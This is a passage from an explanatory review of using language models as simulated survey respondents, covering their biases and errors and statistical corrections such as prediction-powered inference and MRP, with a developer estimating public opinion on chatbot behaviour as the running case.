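3. *Answer.* Let the model generate an answer. Generation is partly random, so the same prompt can give different answers. The developer can also ask for the probability of each option.
4. *Aggregation.* Repeat this for many profiles, in the proportions in which such people occur in the population, and add up the answers.

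Simulating respondents with a language model is cheap. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to simulate each of 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents 30 times, with 27 questions each time. The 60,360 sets of answers cost about $600 when the model answered a few questions at a time and $300 when it answered all 27 at once.

The first and last steps resemble MRP's cells and population counts, but the third step differs. MRP predicts a cell's opinion from answers that a sample of the population gave to the same question, while a language model predicts it from training text that was not drawn as a sample. That text covers only what people who write chose to write about. If the developer's own chatbot simulates the respondents, any lean from its training also enters the estimate of what the public wants from the chatbot.

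Simulating more people reduces noise but not bias. Suppose the model's answers for the minority are fairly evenly split and centre on a figure 7 points from the truth. With 100 simulated people, the typical error is √(7² + 5²), or 8.6 points. With 10,000, it is √(7² + 0.5²), or 7.0. Morris and colleagues observed this with the simulation system THESEUS, whose error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points when they raised the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000. The usual formula would give a sample of 5,000 a margin of error of 1.4 points, but that margin measures only how much the model's output would vary between runs.

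### The first experiments

Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and called it "silicon sampling". They turned thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, into written profiles and had a language model predict each person's vote. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the predictions matched the respondents' actual choices 90% of the time. High accuracy was easier to reach because the profiles included party identification, which nearly determines how most Americans vote. The elections ran from 2012 to 2020, so the training text may also have covered them at length.

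A year later, Bisbee and colleagues published a much less favourable test on the same survey. The simulated averages were close to the real ones, but the answers varied far less from person to person, and the links between people's traits and their opinions were wrong. The same prompt also gave different results over three months. A company can update a commercial model at any time, so a developer may be unable to reproduce an estimate that a decision was based on.

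### National averages and the groups behind them

In a draft paper, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared estimates from about 30 language models with the answers of more than 17,000 Americans to 30 policy questions. They used a 2021 survey so that every model's training text would extend past it, which if anything favours the models. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave national estimates that were off by 8.2 points on average, about the same error as a random sample of two dozen people. It correctly identified the majority side on 25 of the 30 questions, but its largest error was 30 points. The worst models were off by more than 20 points on average, and a newer Gemini model did slightly worse than 2.0 Flash.

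Errors for groups were larger. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a median error of 12 points for Democrats and 25 for Republicans, and every model was less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. Shor and colleagues found that the simulated opinions depended heavily on the party named in the profile and much less on anything else about the person. A developer who asked twelve randomly chosen members of the minority would have an average error of about 11 or 12 points, so the simulation could be more accurate than this small survey for a group like the Democrats but would be far less accurate for a group like the Republicans. The developer could not tell from the simulation's output which kind of group the minority was.

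A substitute for asking would be most useful for small groups. Shor and colleagues tested only one model on them, GPT-3.5, which is now old. Its average error was 29 points for white Republicans and 27 for the 121 Black Republicans in the survey, so on this measure party mattered more than group size. But it correctly predicted the majority view of Black Republicans on only half of the questions, no better than chance, compared with 83% for white Republicans. Lam and colleagues cite a Singaporean study in which simulation worked better for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles than for Malays aged 35 to 44.

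Pew Research Center came to a similar conclusion about digital twins. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that surveys of twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

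Language models seem to estimate opinion much more accurately on questions that pollsters have asked often. Morris and colleagues' system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Newer models, combinations of several models and live news did not help. The 12.8-point error is the more relevant figure for the developer, because polls on presidential approval are very common in the training text, whereas few people have polled the public on how a chatbot should portray surgeons.

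The wording of the prompt is another source of error. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same 200 profiles 100 times, with the traits in a different random order each time. For 13 of the 30 questions, the highest and lowest estimates of support were more than 10 points apart. The widest gap, 20 points, was on abortion in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life. These gaps are between the most extreme runs. The standard deviation between runs was usually only about 2 points, and some of that may come from the randomness with which a model generates answers. The typical effect is therefore small compared with the model's other errors, but when a group's estimated support is near a 40% threshold, a developer could change the result by reordering the traits, perhaps without noticing.

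### Questions that no model could have seen

When a model reproduces the results of a published survey, it may be repeating them from its training data. Researchers can rule this out by recording the model's predictions before anyone answers the question, as two tests did in 2026. One of them produced some of the best results so far for simulated respondents.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, used an annual survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. They built a simulated respondent for each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025, using that person's demographic details and answers to 258 questions. In July 2026, before that year's survey began, they registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey, on topics such as local businesses, housing, trust in Johns Hopkins University and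 fear of deportation. Then 1,161 real residents answered the 22 questions.

The simulation predicted well which questions would get high or low answers. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.71, compared with about 0.2 for two statistical predictions made from the 2025 answers alone. Memory of the 2024 survey doesn't explain the result, because leaving out the ten questions that had appeared in it raised the correlation to 0.80. The simulation also predicted which questions would divide city from county residents (0.88) and Black from white residents (0.68). These figures are rough because there were only 22 questions, and the 95% interval for the 0.71 correlation runs from 0.34 to 0.90.

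The simulation predicted levels less reliably than rankings. With answers rescaled from 0 to 100, the median error was 6 points, but 8 of the 22 predictions were off by more than 10. The simulation usually got the direction of the difference between Black and white residents right, but it did not identify the questions on which that difference was large. It did better on behaviour and experiences than on attitudes, and its largest errors concerned things that depend on a particular street or housing market. It also predicted that only 4% of residents would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but 56% knew nothing about it. Bafna and colleagues note that Pew also found that simulations overstated people's knowledge. Simulated respondents may therefore give firm opinions on a chatbot feature that most real people have never come across.

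Bafna and colleagues recommend the method for choosing which draft questions to put to real people, and their evidence supports that use. A developer who has forty possible questions about chatbot behaviour but can afford to ask only ten could run a simulation to find those most likely to divide the public. A wrong prediction would waste a place in the questionnaire, but the opinions would still come from real people.

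In the other test, Verasight recorded simulated forecasts for 14 Senate races five weeks before the November 2026 midterms. For each state, it drew 1,000 profiles from a population table of 21 million cells and used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to estimate how likely each profile was to vote for each party. This method is close to MRP, with a language model in place of the regression.

| | Simulated respondents | Polling averages on the same date |
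|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the lead | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Correct winners, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

By the same calculation as for the British constituencies, about 47% of the simulation's error and 35% of the polls' error was shared by all the races. Without this shared lean, the typical error would have been about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls, so the simulation was not much worse than the polls at estimating the differences between states. The language model may not have caused all of the lean, because Verasight had calibrated its population table to the 2024 election and the 2026 electorate was more Democratic.

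Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result. But it finalized its forecasts before the vote, used a leading model, and compared the forecasts with polls in general rather than only its own. Still, a company that sells simulated respondents might have built a better system, and 14 races in one election are too few to settle which method is more accurate. Elections are also an easier test than opinions about chatbots, for both language models and MRP.

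### Too little variation within groups, too much difference between them

When language models simulate a population's answers, they often produce too little disagreement among members of the same group and too large a difference between the averages of different groups.

In the Baltimore study, simulated residents' answers varied less than real residents' answers. With answers on a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance was 0.06 among simulated residents and 0.10 among real ones. When asked how often they walk, 85% of simulated residents answered "a few times a week", compared with 16% of real residents. Lam and colleagues also found too little variation in simulated answers for Singapore, although the simulated averages were moderately accurate.

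Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured how much simulated answers exaggerate differences between groups. They tested four models, from a small Llama to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. For each question, they calculated how much of the variation in answers is explained by a trait such as political views. Americans' political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real answers about confidence in banks, but up to 67% in simulated answers. For attitudes to gender roles, which are close to the developer's question, they explain about 10% of the variation in real answers and 60% to 69% in simulated ones.

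If two groups of equal size together answer "yes" to a yes/no question 50% of the time, the share of variation explained by group is the square of the gap between their "yes" rates. A share of 1.5% means a gap of about 12 points, such as 44% against 56%. The models' share of 67% means a gap of about 82 points, or 9% against 91%, so they greatly exaggerated a slight tendency.

Chen and colleagues found that the models exaggerated gaps between groups by a factor of two to four. Using the simulations to find the group that most supported something would have given the wrong group at least half the time. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one. But when the researchers asked the models for probabilities instead of single answers, the simulated distributions for the whole US population were close to the real ones.

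On yes/no questions, the two errors are connected. If a share *p* of a group says yes, the variance within the group is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. So if a model produces too little variation within a group, its estimate for that group is too close to 0% or 100%. On a five-point scale, a model can miss most of the variation and still get the average right.

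The effect on a decision depends on the decision rule. The next table uses the 40% veto rule described earlier and a population split into a majority group (80%) and a minority group (20%).

| | Majority group | Minority | Whole population | Does the minority block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True support | 55% | 45% | 53% | No |
| Gap tripled | 65% | 35% | 59% | Yes |
| Everyone gives their group's most common answer | 100% | 0% | 80% | Yes |
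| Gap reduced to a fifth | 51% | 49% | 51% | No |

A simple majority vote gives the same result in every row. A chatbot that used the more equal portrayal in proportion to public support would use it in 59% or 80% of stories instead of 53%. Under the veto rule, exaggeration produces a false objection from the minority. The last row looks harmless only because the minority in this example has no objection. If its true support were 35% and the simulation estimated 48%, the rule would miss a real objection.

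That last error occurred in the Senate test, where simulated voters got the direction of most demographic differences right but made them too small. Morris and colleagues also found that THESEUS pulled every party's supporters towards an even split. Its errors were 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, but only 6.6 for the whole sample, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. It is unclear why the results conflict. Demographic groups differ a lot in how they vote, which leaves more room for compression, and very little in how much they trust banks, which leaves more room for exaggeration. But the studies also used different models, prompts and questions. A developer can't shrink every simulated difference by a standard factor, because for some questions the differences need to be enlarged.

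### Twins built from long profiles

Giving the model more information about each person, a possible remedy for its reliance on stereotypes, has had mixed results. Peng and colleagues compared digital twins that had a person's answers to more than 500 questions with simulations that received less information.

| Information about the person | Individual accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
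|---|---|---|
| Full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |

The hundreds of extra answers made no significant difference to accuracy, though they did help the model to rank people. Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins:

- *Insufficient individuation:* the twins are too much alike.
- *Stereotyping:* a twin resembles the typical member of its demographic group more than it resembles the actual person.
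- *Representation bias:* twins match some groups of people better than others.
- *Ideological bias:* the twins' answers lean in a political direction compared with those of the people they represent.
- *Hyper-rationality:* twins choose more rationally than people do.

Representation bias and ideological bias are the most serious biases for a developer who combines groups, because the first concentrates errors on certain people and the second is a source of shared error.

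A Stanford study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gives much more encouraging results. The researchers built an AI interviewer that talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants also completed several surveys twice, two weeks apart. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The researchers withheld the answers it had to predict and removed questions that overlapped too closely with the information it received.

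| Method of prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude with both | 72.8% |
| Decision trees with survey answers, no language model | 72.6% |
| Open-weight language model trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

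People repeat only 79.5% of their own answers, so that is a more reasonable target for a simulation than 100%. Using interviews and surveys together closed about two thirds of the gap between the score from always guessing the most common answer and that target. It also roughly halved seven of the eight distortions that Park and colleagues measured, including biased averages and missing variation. It did not help with choices in economic games played for real money, where the simulations remained too rational.

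Differences in the questions probably explain much of the contrast with Peng and colleagues' twins. Park and colleagues predicted views on politics, religion and family from interviews and surveys about similar subjects. Peng and colleagues used personality tests, cognitive tests and economic preferences to predict reactions to new material, such as whether someone would share a particular article. The models and the measures of accuracy also differed. A twin of someone who had talked at length about gender roles might well predict that person's view of how a chatbot should portray surgeons, but a twin built from a personality test would be less likely to.

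The decision trees did as well as Claude without using a language model, because they could learn from other participants' answers to the same question. Where a developer already has such answers, the language model may add little. Its advantage is on questions that nobody has answered yet, which the decision trees cannot handle.

Detailed twins help less with the developer's minority, because each one requires a couple of hours of a real person's time. The method lets the developer learn more from people who took part, but it adds no one from a group that did not. Even if the developer interviewed the twelve members of the minority and built twins that answered every later question exactly as those people would, the estimate for the minority would still have the sampling error of twelve people, about 14 points.

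### Realistic answers from unrealistic people

Simulated respondents can match a population's overall level of support on every question and still combine answers in ways that no real person does. Suppose half of a population supports both of two proposals and the other half supports neither, so each proposal has 50% support. A simulation in which the two answers are independent also shows 50% support for each, but half of its respondents support exactly one proposal, which nobody in the real population does.

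In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (October 2026), Kumagae and Kaneko measured how well simulated respondents cover a real population. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and calculated the distance from each real person to the most similar simulated one. They then took this distance for the hardest-to-match people and divided it by the equivalent distance when real people were matched to another real sample. A score of 1 means that the simulated sample covers the population as well as another sample of real people would, and higher scores mean worse coverage. They used data on Americans from the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies, and ran the comparison separately for hundreds of demographic groups.

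| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of answers and how pairs of them go together | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn at random from the group's real answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same six, corrected to match the real answers to each question | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

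All six language models did worse than drawing each answer separately at random, a method that ignores every connection between a person's opinions. The two statistical methods had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people whose answers they were meant to match. But even after the language models' answers were corrected question by question with the same real data, they did worse than the statistical model that also captured how pairs of answers go together.

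The models failed in two ways. Some simulated people whose opinions clustered around typical sets, so real people with unusual views had no counterpart. On the election survey, others produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. Simulating more people helped only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, three models the researchers could run at that scale still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey. Stronger models and longer prompts improved some scores, but no version matched the statistical model.

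This failure would not affect a majority vote on one question at a time, which never uses these combinations. It does affect rules that group like-minded people, such as those that form opinion clusters in Polis or choose a set of statements to represent a population proportionally. In the example of the two proposals, such a rule should find two blocs of 50%, but from the simulated answers it would find four blocs of 25%. Two of those four would consist of people who do not exist, and the rule might give each of these two blocs a share of the outcome.

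## Correcting modelled answers with a small sample of asked ones

A developer can't tell how wrong simulated answers are from those answers alone, but can find out by asking a few real people the same question. These people form a calibration sample, whose answers the developer uses to measure and correct the model's errors. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known way to do this, which works with predictions from any model.

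The developer first averages the model's predictions over the whole population. They then ask a random sample of people the question, predict the same people's answers with the same model, and add the average gap between the two:

estimate = average of *f* over the population + average of (*y* − *f*) over the people asked

Here *f* is a person's predicted answer and *y* is their actual answer. Suppose the predictions average 58% support over the population. The developer asks 100 people, whose predicted support averages 57%, and 49% of them support the proposal. The average of *y* − *f* is therefore −8 points, and adding this to 58% gives a corrected estimate of 50%. This is one point higher than the direct estimate of 49% because the average prediction is one point lower in the sample than in the population, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too few supporters.

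If the model's estimates had all been 20 points higher, the first average would rise by 20 points and the gap would grow by 20, so the corrected estimate would still be 50%. The correction removes the model's average error, whatever its size. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator", as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge.

### How much the predictions add

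The corrected estimate has a variance of

Var(*y* − *f*) / *n* + Var(*f*) / *N*

where *n* is the number of people asked and *N* is the number for whom the developer has only predictions. *N* is usually large, which makes the second term negligible. Precision then depends on how much the gap between answer and prediction varies from person to person.

Suppose the population is evenly split, so yes/no answers have a standard deviation of 50 points. Suppose also that the predictions are probabilities with a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.5 with the answers. The variance of the gap between answers and predictions is 50² + 25² − 2 × 0.5 × 50 × 25, or 1,875, compared with 2,500 for the answers alone. The typical error with 100 people falls from 5 points to 4.3, which is what the developer would get by asking 133 people without using predictions.

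The same correlation brings no gain if the predictions are simulated yes/no answers, which also have a standard deviation of 50 points. The variance of the gap is then 2,500, and with a weaker correlation the correction adds more noise than it removes. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the predictions a weight *λ* (lambda):

estimate = average *y* among the people asked + *λ* × (average *f* in the population − average *f* among the people asked)

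A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The best weight is the covariance of answers and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) shows that when this weight is between 0 and 1, the estimate's variance is Var(*y*) × (1 − *ρ*²) / *n*, where *ρ* is the correlation between predictions and answers. The next table applies the two formulas to simulated yes/no answers in an evenly split population.

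| Correlation between predictions and answers | What 100 people are worth with the best weight | With a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 102 | 59 |
| 0.20 | 104 | 63 |
| 0.35 | 114 | 77 |
| 0.50 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.70 | 196 | 167 |
| 0.90 | 526 | 500 |

Current language models are near the top of this table. The answers of Peng and colleagues' digital twins had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real people's answers, or 0.15 when the twins were built only from demographic traits. The lower figure applies here because the correction needs predictions for people who weren't asked, and a developer usually knows only their demographic traits. A stronger model may not help much. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only demographic traits, it did barely better than always guessing the most common answer.

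Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a model is for this purpose. A model that predicts 50% for everybody in an evenly split population gets the average right but adds nothing to the sample, because its predictions do not vary. A model that puts everybody 20 points too high but captures the differences between people would be very useful.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction with 100 human answers per question. The three questions were about Americans' daily calorie intake, their standard of living compared with their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Before correction, the error averaged between 35% and 86% of the true value, depending on how the researchers generated the modelled answers. Correction with a tuned weight reduced it to between 3% and 5%.

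Most of the precision came from the 100 people's answers. Adding simulated answers increased the effective sample size by about 14% in the best case, calorie intake, which narrows the uncertainty interval by only 6%. In the other cases the increase was 1% to 6%. With the weight fixed at 1, the effective sample size fell from 100 to between 27 and 86. Krsteski and colleagues used small models such as GPT-4o mini, so newer ones might do somewhat better.

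### Who has to be in the calibration sample

The method requires the people asked to be a random sample of the population, though it doesn't require the model to be accurate. Suppose true support is 50% and the model predicts 58%, but supporters are twice as likely as opponents to answer, so about 67% of respondents are supporters. If predictions and answers are related as in the example above, with a correlation of 0.5, the corrected estimate is 62.5%, and the correction has increased the error from 8 points to 12.5.

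A sample of volunteers can still be used to correct modelled answers under two further assumptions, according to *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, a review by Hou and Wang (2026). Volunteers must answer like other people with the same recorded traits, as MRP also assumes, and the developer must correctly model either who volunteers or what people answer.

The model must also not have learned from the calibration sample. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a South Korean survey in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of true and false claims about COVID-19. The study used 74 of them as the calibration sample and predicted the ratings of the rest. People's actual ratings of the false claims averaged 2.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

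| Source of the predictions | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with no examples, all claims at once | 1.77 | 2.12 |
| Prompt with no examples, one claim at a time | 2.01 | 2.12 |
| Prompt with five examples, all claims at once | 2.06 | 2.11 |
| Prompt with five examples, one claim at a time | 2.02 | 2.11 |
| Model trained on the 74 people's answers | 1.57 | 1.58 |

The correction barely changed the trained model's estimate. A model that has memorised the 74 people's answers predicts them almost perfectly, so the average gap between its predictions and their answers is close to zero even if its predictions for everybody else are badly wrong. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, which means training on one part of the sample, measuring the gap on the other part, then swapping the parts.

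With the four prompts, the correction made the worst model more accurate and the three that were already accurate slightly less so. All four corrected figures are nearly the same, which suggests they mostly reflect the average answer of the 74 people. A developer without the other 1,392 answers could not have known which models to leave uncorrected.

A developer with only a few human answers must decide how many to use for training and how many for correction. Krsteski and colleagues recommend using most of them for correction if the goal is an accurate average. Choi and colleagues also wanted to reproduce how beliefs relate to people's traits, which adjusting an average cannot do. They got their best results from a different model trained on data from the 74 people.

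### One correction for groups with different errors

A correction that fixes the estimate for the whole population can still leave the estimate for every group wrong. Suppose the model overestimates support by 5 points in a majority that makes up 80% of the population and by 20 points in a minority that makes up the rest. Its overall error is 8 points. Subtracting 8 points from both groups' estimates corrects the total, but leaves the majority's estimate 3 points too low and the minority's 12 points too high. If the minority's true support is 35%, the model estimates 55% and the correction lowers this to 47%, which is still too high for the minority to use the 40% veto rule described earlier.

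The developer could instead correct the minority's estimate using only its own members. If 20 of the 100 people asked belong to the minority and the correlation within the group is 0.5, that estimate is unbiased, with a typical error of about 9 points, compared with about 11 for the direct estimate. For the twelve minority members in the developer's original survey, the predictions would reduce the typical error from 14.4 points to 12.5, as much as asking four more people would. Even this gain assumes that the model predicts differences within the minority as well as it does elsewhere. Choi and colleagues' best trained model scored 0.85 for reproducing the links between traits and beliefs in the whole sample, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.40 for conservatives. The sample included 215 conservatives, and the interval for their score runs from 0.00 to 0.65.

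Matching the simulated people to the population does not solve the problem, and it can make the overall estimate less accurate. In an example from Hou and Wang, two equal groups have 30% and 70% support, so overall support is 50%. A simulation draws 70% of its people from the first group and estimates support at 40% and 80%, for a total of 52%. Correcting the mix of people raises the total to 60%, because having too many people from the less supportive group had partly offset the overestimates of support.

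### Ten methods compared on Korean data

Comparing corrected simulations with uncorrected ones leaves out the methods statisticians already use for small groups. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, compared simulated answers with those methods on the same samples of real people. Kim registered the methods, measures and decision rule before the comparison, although a small pilot had informed the predictions.

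The data came from the Korea Media Panel Survey, which covers media use among the members of several thousand households. Kim divided respondents into 14 groups by sex and seven age bands, and treated each group's average in the full 2024 survey of 8,675 people as the true value. The methods estimated these averages from samples of 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 people, with 200 random draws of each size. In a harder version, Kim left one group out of the sample and estimated its average from the other 13, repeating this for every group. A third version used the 2024 sample to estimate the 2025 averages.

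The simulated answers came from two language models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's EXAONE, each of which had answered as about 8,000 Koreans described to it. Kim tried two ways of using them. The first treats the simulated figure for each group as a prior, which in effect adds a number of simulated people to that group's sample. The second compares simulated and real figures in the groups that the sample reached, estimates how the gap changes with age, and subtracts the estimated gap from the simulated figure for every group. This second method is related to prediction-powered inference, but it works on group averages and lets the correction differ by age.

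The table gives the average error in percentage points on the six questions that every method could handle. For the prior and the correction, it shows the results with EXAONE. The last row is an eleventh method that Kim added after seeing the other results.

| Method | 100 asked, all groups | 800 asked, all groups | 100 asked, group left out | 800 asked, group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous full survey, unchanged | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
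| Previous survey as a prior | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| MRP | 6.5 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| Pooling towards the overall average | 7.5 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 12.6 |
| Simulated answers as a prior | 7.8 | 3.6 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Simulated answers, corrected | 8.0 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| Simple regression on age and sex | 9.2 | 7.3 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Direct estimates | 10.9 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 12.1 |
| Raking | 10.9 | 4.7 | 12.1 | 11.3 |
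| Overall average for every group | 12.2 | 11.3 | 13.0 | 12.1 |
| MRP with Gemini's answers as a predictor | 5.5 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 3.7 |

Among the methods that used only the sample, MRP was the most accurate at every sample size when all groups were represented. With 100 respondents, it was as accurate as direct estimates would be with about 384. Direct estimates were still less accurate than MRP at 800 respondents, although Kim had predicted they would match it between 200 and 400.

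The previous survey, which had 9,699 respondents, did better than MRP in small samples. When Kim drew equally small samples from that survey, they did worse than MRP at every size. A developer who already has a large, recent survey on the same question should use it, but no such survey exists for most questions about chatbots.

Using simulated answers as a prior failed for groups left out of the sample. If nobody from a group is sampled, its estimate comes only from the simulated people and stays at the raw simulated figure, however many people from other groups answer. The error for these groups therefore stayed at 14.4 points at every sample size, which is worse than giving every group the overall average.

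The correction could be applied to a missing group because it used the age pattern from the other groups. With 50 respondents, its average error for a missing group was 9.5 points, compared with 11.1 for MRP. It was more accurate than MRP in about 93% of the draws, short of the 97.5% that Kim's rule required. Its advantage shrank to 0.3 points against a version of MRP that also used the order of the age bands. With 100 respondents, it no longer had an advantage even over ordinary MRP, and with 400, MRP was clearly more accurate. Collecting more answers made the measured gap more precise, but a straight line in age could not capture all of the simulation's errors.

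### Simulated answers as a predictor

Simulated answers did help when Kim put them inside the multilevel model, next to age and sex. With *s* as the log-odds of the simulated figure for a group, measured from its average across groups, the regression is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *c* × *sex* + *a*(age) + *γ* × *s*

The model estimates *γ* from the groups that the sample reached. If simulated differences between those groups tend to be twice as large as the real ones, *γ* will be about one half, and if they are unrelated to the real ones, it will be close to zero. The developer therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether the simulation exaggerates or understates the differences between groups. If the simulated answers are all too high or too low by the same amount, the baseline *b* corrects for that.

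Adding Gemini's answers to MRP reduced its average error for a missing group by 2.8 points with 50 respondents, 2.1 with 100 and 0.9 with 800. Adding EXAONE's answers reduced it by less than one point at every sample size. Gemini's answers had been worse than EXAONE's when Kim corrected them directly, which again shows that a model's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it will improve MRP. Kim calls the result exploratory because the registered plan did not include this method.

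The groups that are hardest to survey may also be missing from the simulation. The profiles Kim used included nobody under 19, so the simulated "teenagers" were all 19, while those in the survey were 10 to 19. The simulated figures differed by 11.8 points from the real teenagers' figures, but by only 7.5 from those of real 19-year-olds. A developer should check that the source of the profiles includes the minority in question, with roughly the right mix of ages and education.

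A rule that protects the worst-off group needs estimates to be judged by their largest error for any single group. In small samples with a group left out, using simulated answers as a prior gave the largest average error of any method, but its worst error for a single group was 42 points, compared with 50 for MRP. Kim notes that this happened because the simulation's largest error was smaller than MRP's worst extrapolation, which is not guaranteed in other data.

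MRP's uncertainty intervals were too narrow. Across Kim's eight questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800. When Kim used the 2024 sample to estimate opinions in 2025, this coverage rate fell from about 69% to 52% as the sample grew. Extra respondents narrowed the intervals but did not remove the model's bias. Adding simulated answers as a predictor did not improve coverage.

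All eight questions were about media use, such as whether people watched YouTube or used a messaging app, and none were about opinions. That probably favours MRP, because media use depends strongly on age. It may also favour the simulations, which predicted behaviour better than attitudes in the Baltimore study described earlier. The missing groups were also easy to estimate from similar ones. When Kim left out women in their twenties, the sample still contained men in their twenties. An ethnic minority missing from a survey about chatbots has no such obviously similar group, so the errors could be much larger.

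### Which questions to ask people

A developer with many questions can also use predictions to decide where real answers are most needed. In Ye and Yoganarasimhan's method, the important quantity for each question is *A*, the variance that remains per respondent after the best correction. If the predictions track people's answers closely, *A* is small and a few respondents are enough. The number of people to ask is proportional to

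√(*w* × *A* / *c*)

where *w* is the question's importance and *c* is the cost of one answer.

Suppose two equally important questions each divide the public evenly. Predictions correlate at 0.8 with answers to the first, so √*A* is 30 points, and at zero with answers to the second, so √*A* is 50 points. A developer who can collect 800 answers should collect 300 for the first question and 500 for the second. This reduces the average squared error by about 6% compared with an equal split, which is a modest gain given how much the two questions differ in predictability.

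Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the method on 68 questions from the digital-twin data that Peng and colleagues used and on 133 from a large 2024 election survey. Compared with asking every question of the same number of people and ignoring the model, it reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% on the first set and 10.5% on the second. The same accuracy would therefore take about a tenth fewer human answers. Most of the gain came from moving respondents between questions. Correction alone reduced the error by only 3.6% and 1.5%. For 26 of the 68 questions and 40 of the 133, the best weight on the language model was zero.

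Nobody can calculate *A* before people have answered, so the researchers predict it from the wording of the question, using an archive of earlier questions that both people and the language model have answered. The new questions must therefore resemble the archived ones. A bad prediction of *A* wastes some respondents but does not bias the estimates, because each question still gets its own correction from real answers.

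The formula also applies to groups, where it produces a very different survey from a random national sample. If a developer needs an equally precise estimate for each of twenty groups, and the groups are equally hard to predict and equally costly to reach, it should split 1,000 interviews into 50 per group, whatever the groups' sizes. If members of one small minority cost four times as much to find, the formula halves that group's number relative to the others, to about 26, which is still about twice the twelve that the developer's random sample happened to include.

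### Intervals without any new answers

When the developer has no human answers to the new question, the simulated answers alone give no usable measure of uncertainty. Hou and Wang calculate that if true support is 45% and a language model's answers centre on 50%, a standard 95% interval contains the truth 81% of the time with 100 simulated people, but only 11% of the time with 1,000.

In *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, Tan and Zrnic (2026) propose estimating the likely error from past questions. The developer collects earlier cases with both real and simulated answers, subtracts the simulated figure from the real one in each, and uses the range of these gaps to shift and widen the interval for the new question. With 39 past gaps, if the new gap is equally likely to take any rank among the 40, it has a 2 in 40 chance of being the smallest or largest. Adding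 the smallest and largest past gaps to the new simulated figure therefore gives the ends of a 95% interval. This calculation leaves out sampling error, which the full method also allows for.

Tan and Zrnic tried this on Americans' average ratings, from 0 to 100, of political parties and social groups. They measured the errors of GPT-3.5's simulated answers on 33 averages from 2016 and used those errors to build intervals for the same 33 averages in 2020. These intervals contained the 2020 average in 97% of cases, above the target of 85%, compared with 3% for intervals that treated the simulated answers as real.

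The intervals were wide, with a median width of about 30 points. A yes/no question put to roughly 23 randomly chosen people would give an equally narrow interval at the same 85% level. With the 40% veto rule, an interval that wide would show which side of the threshold a group was on only if its support was roughly 15 points or more away.

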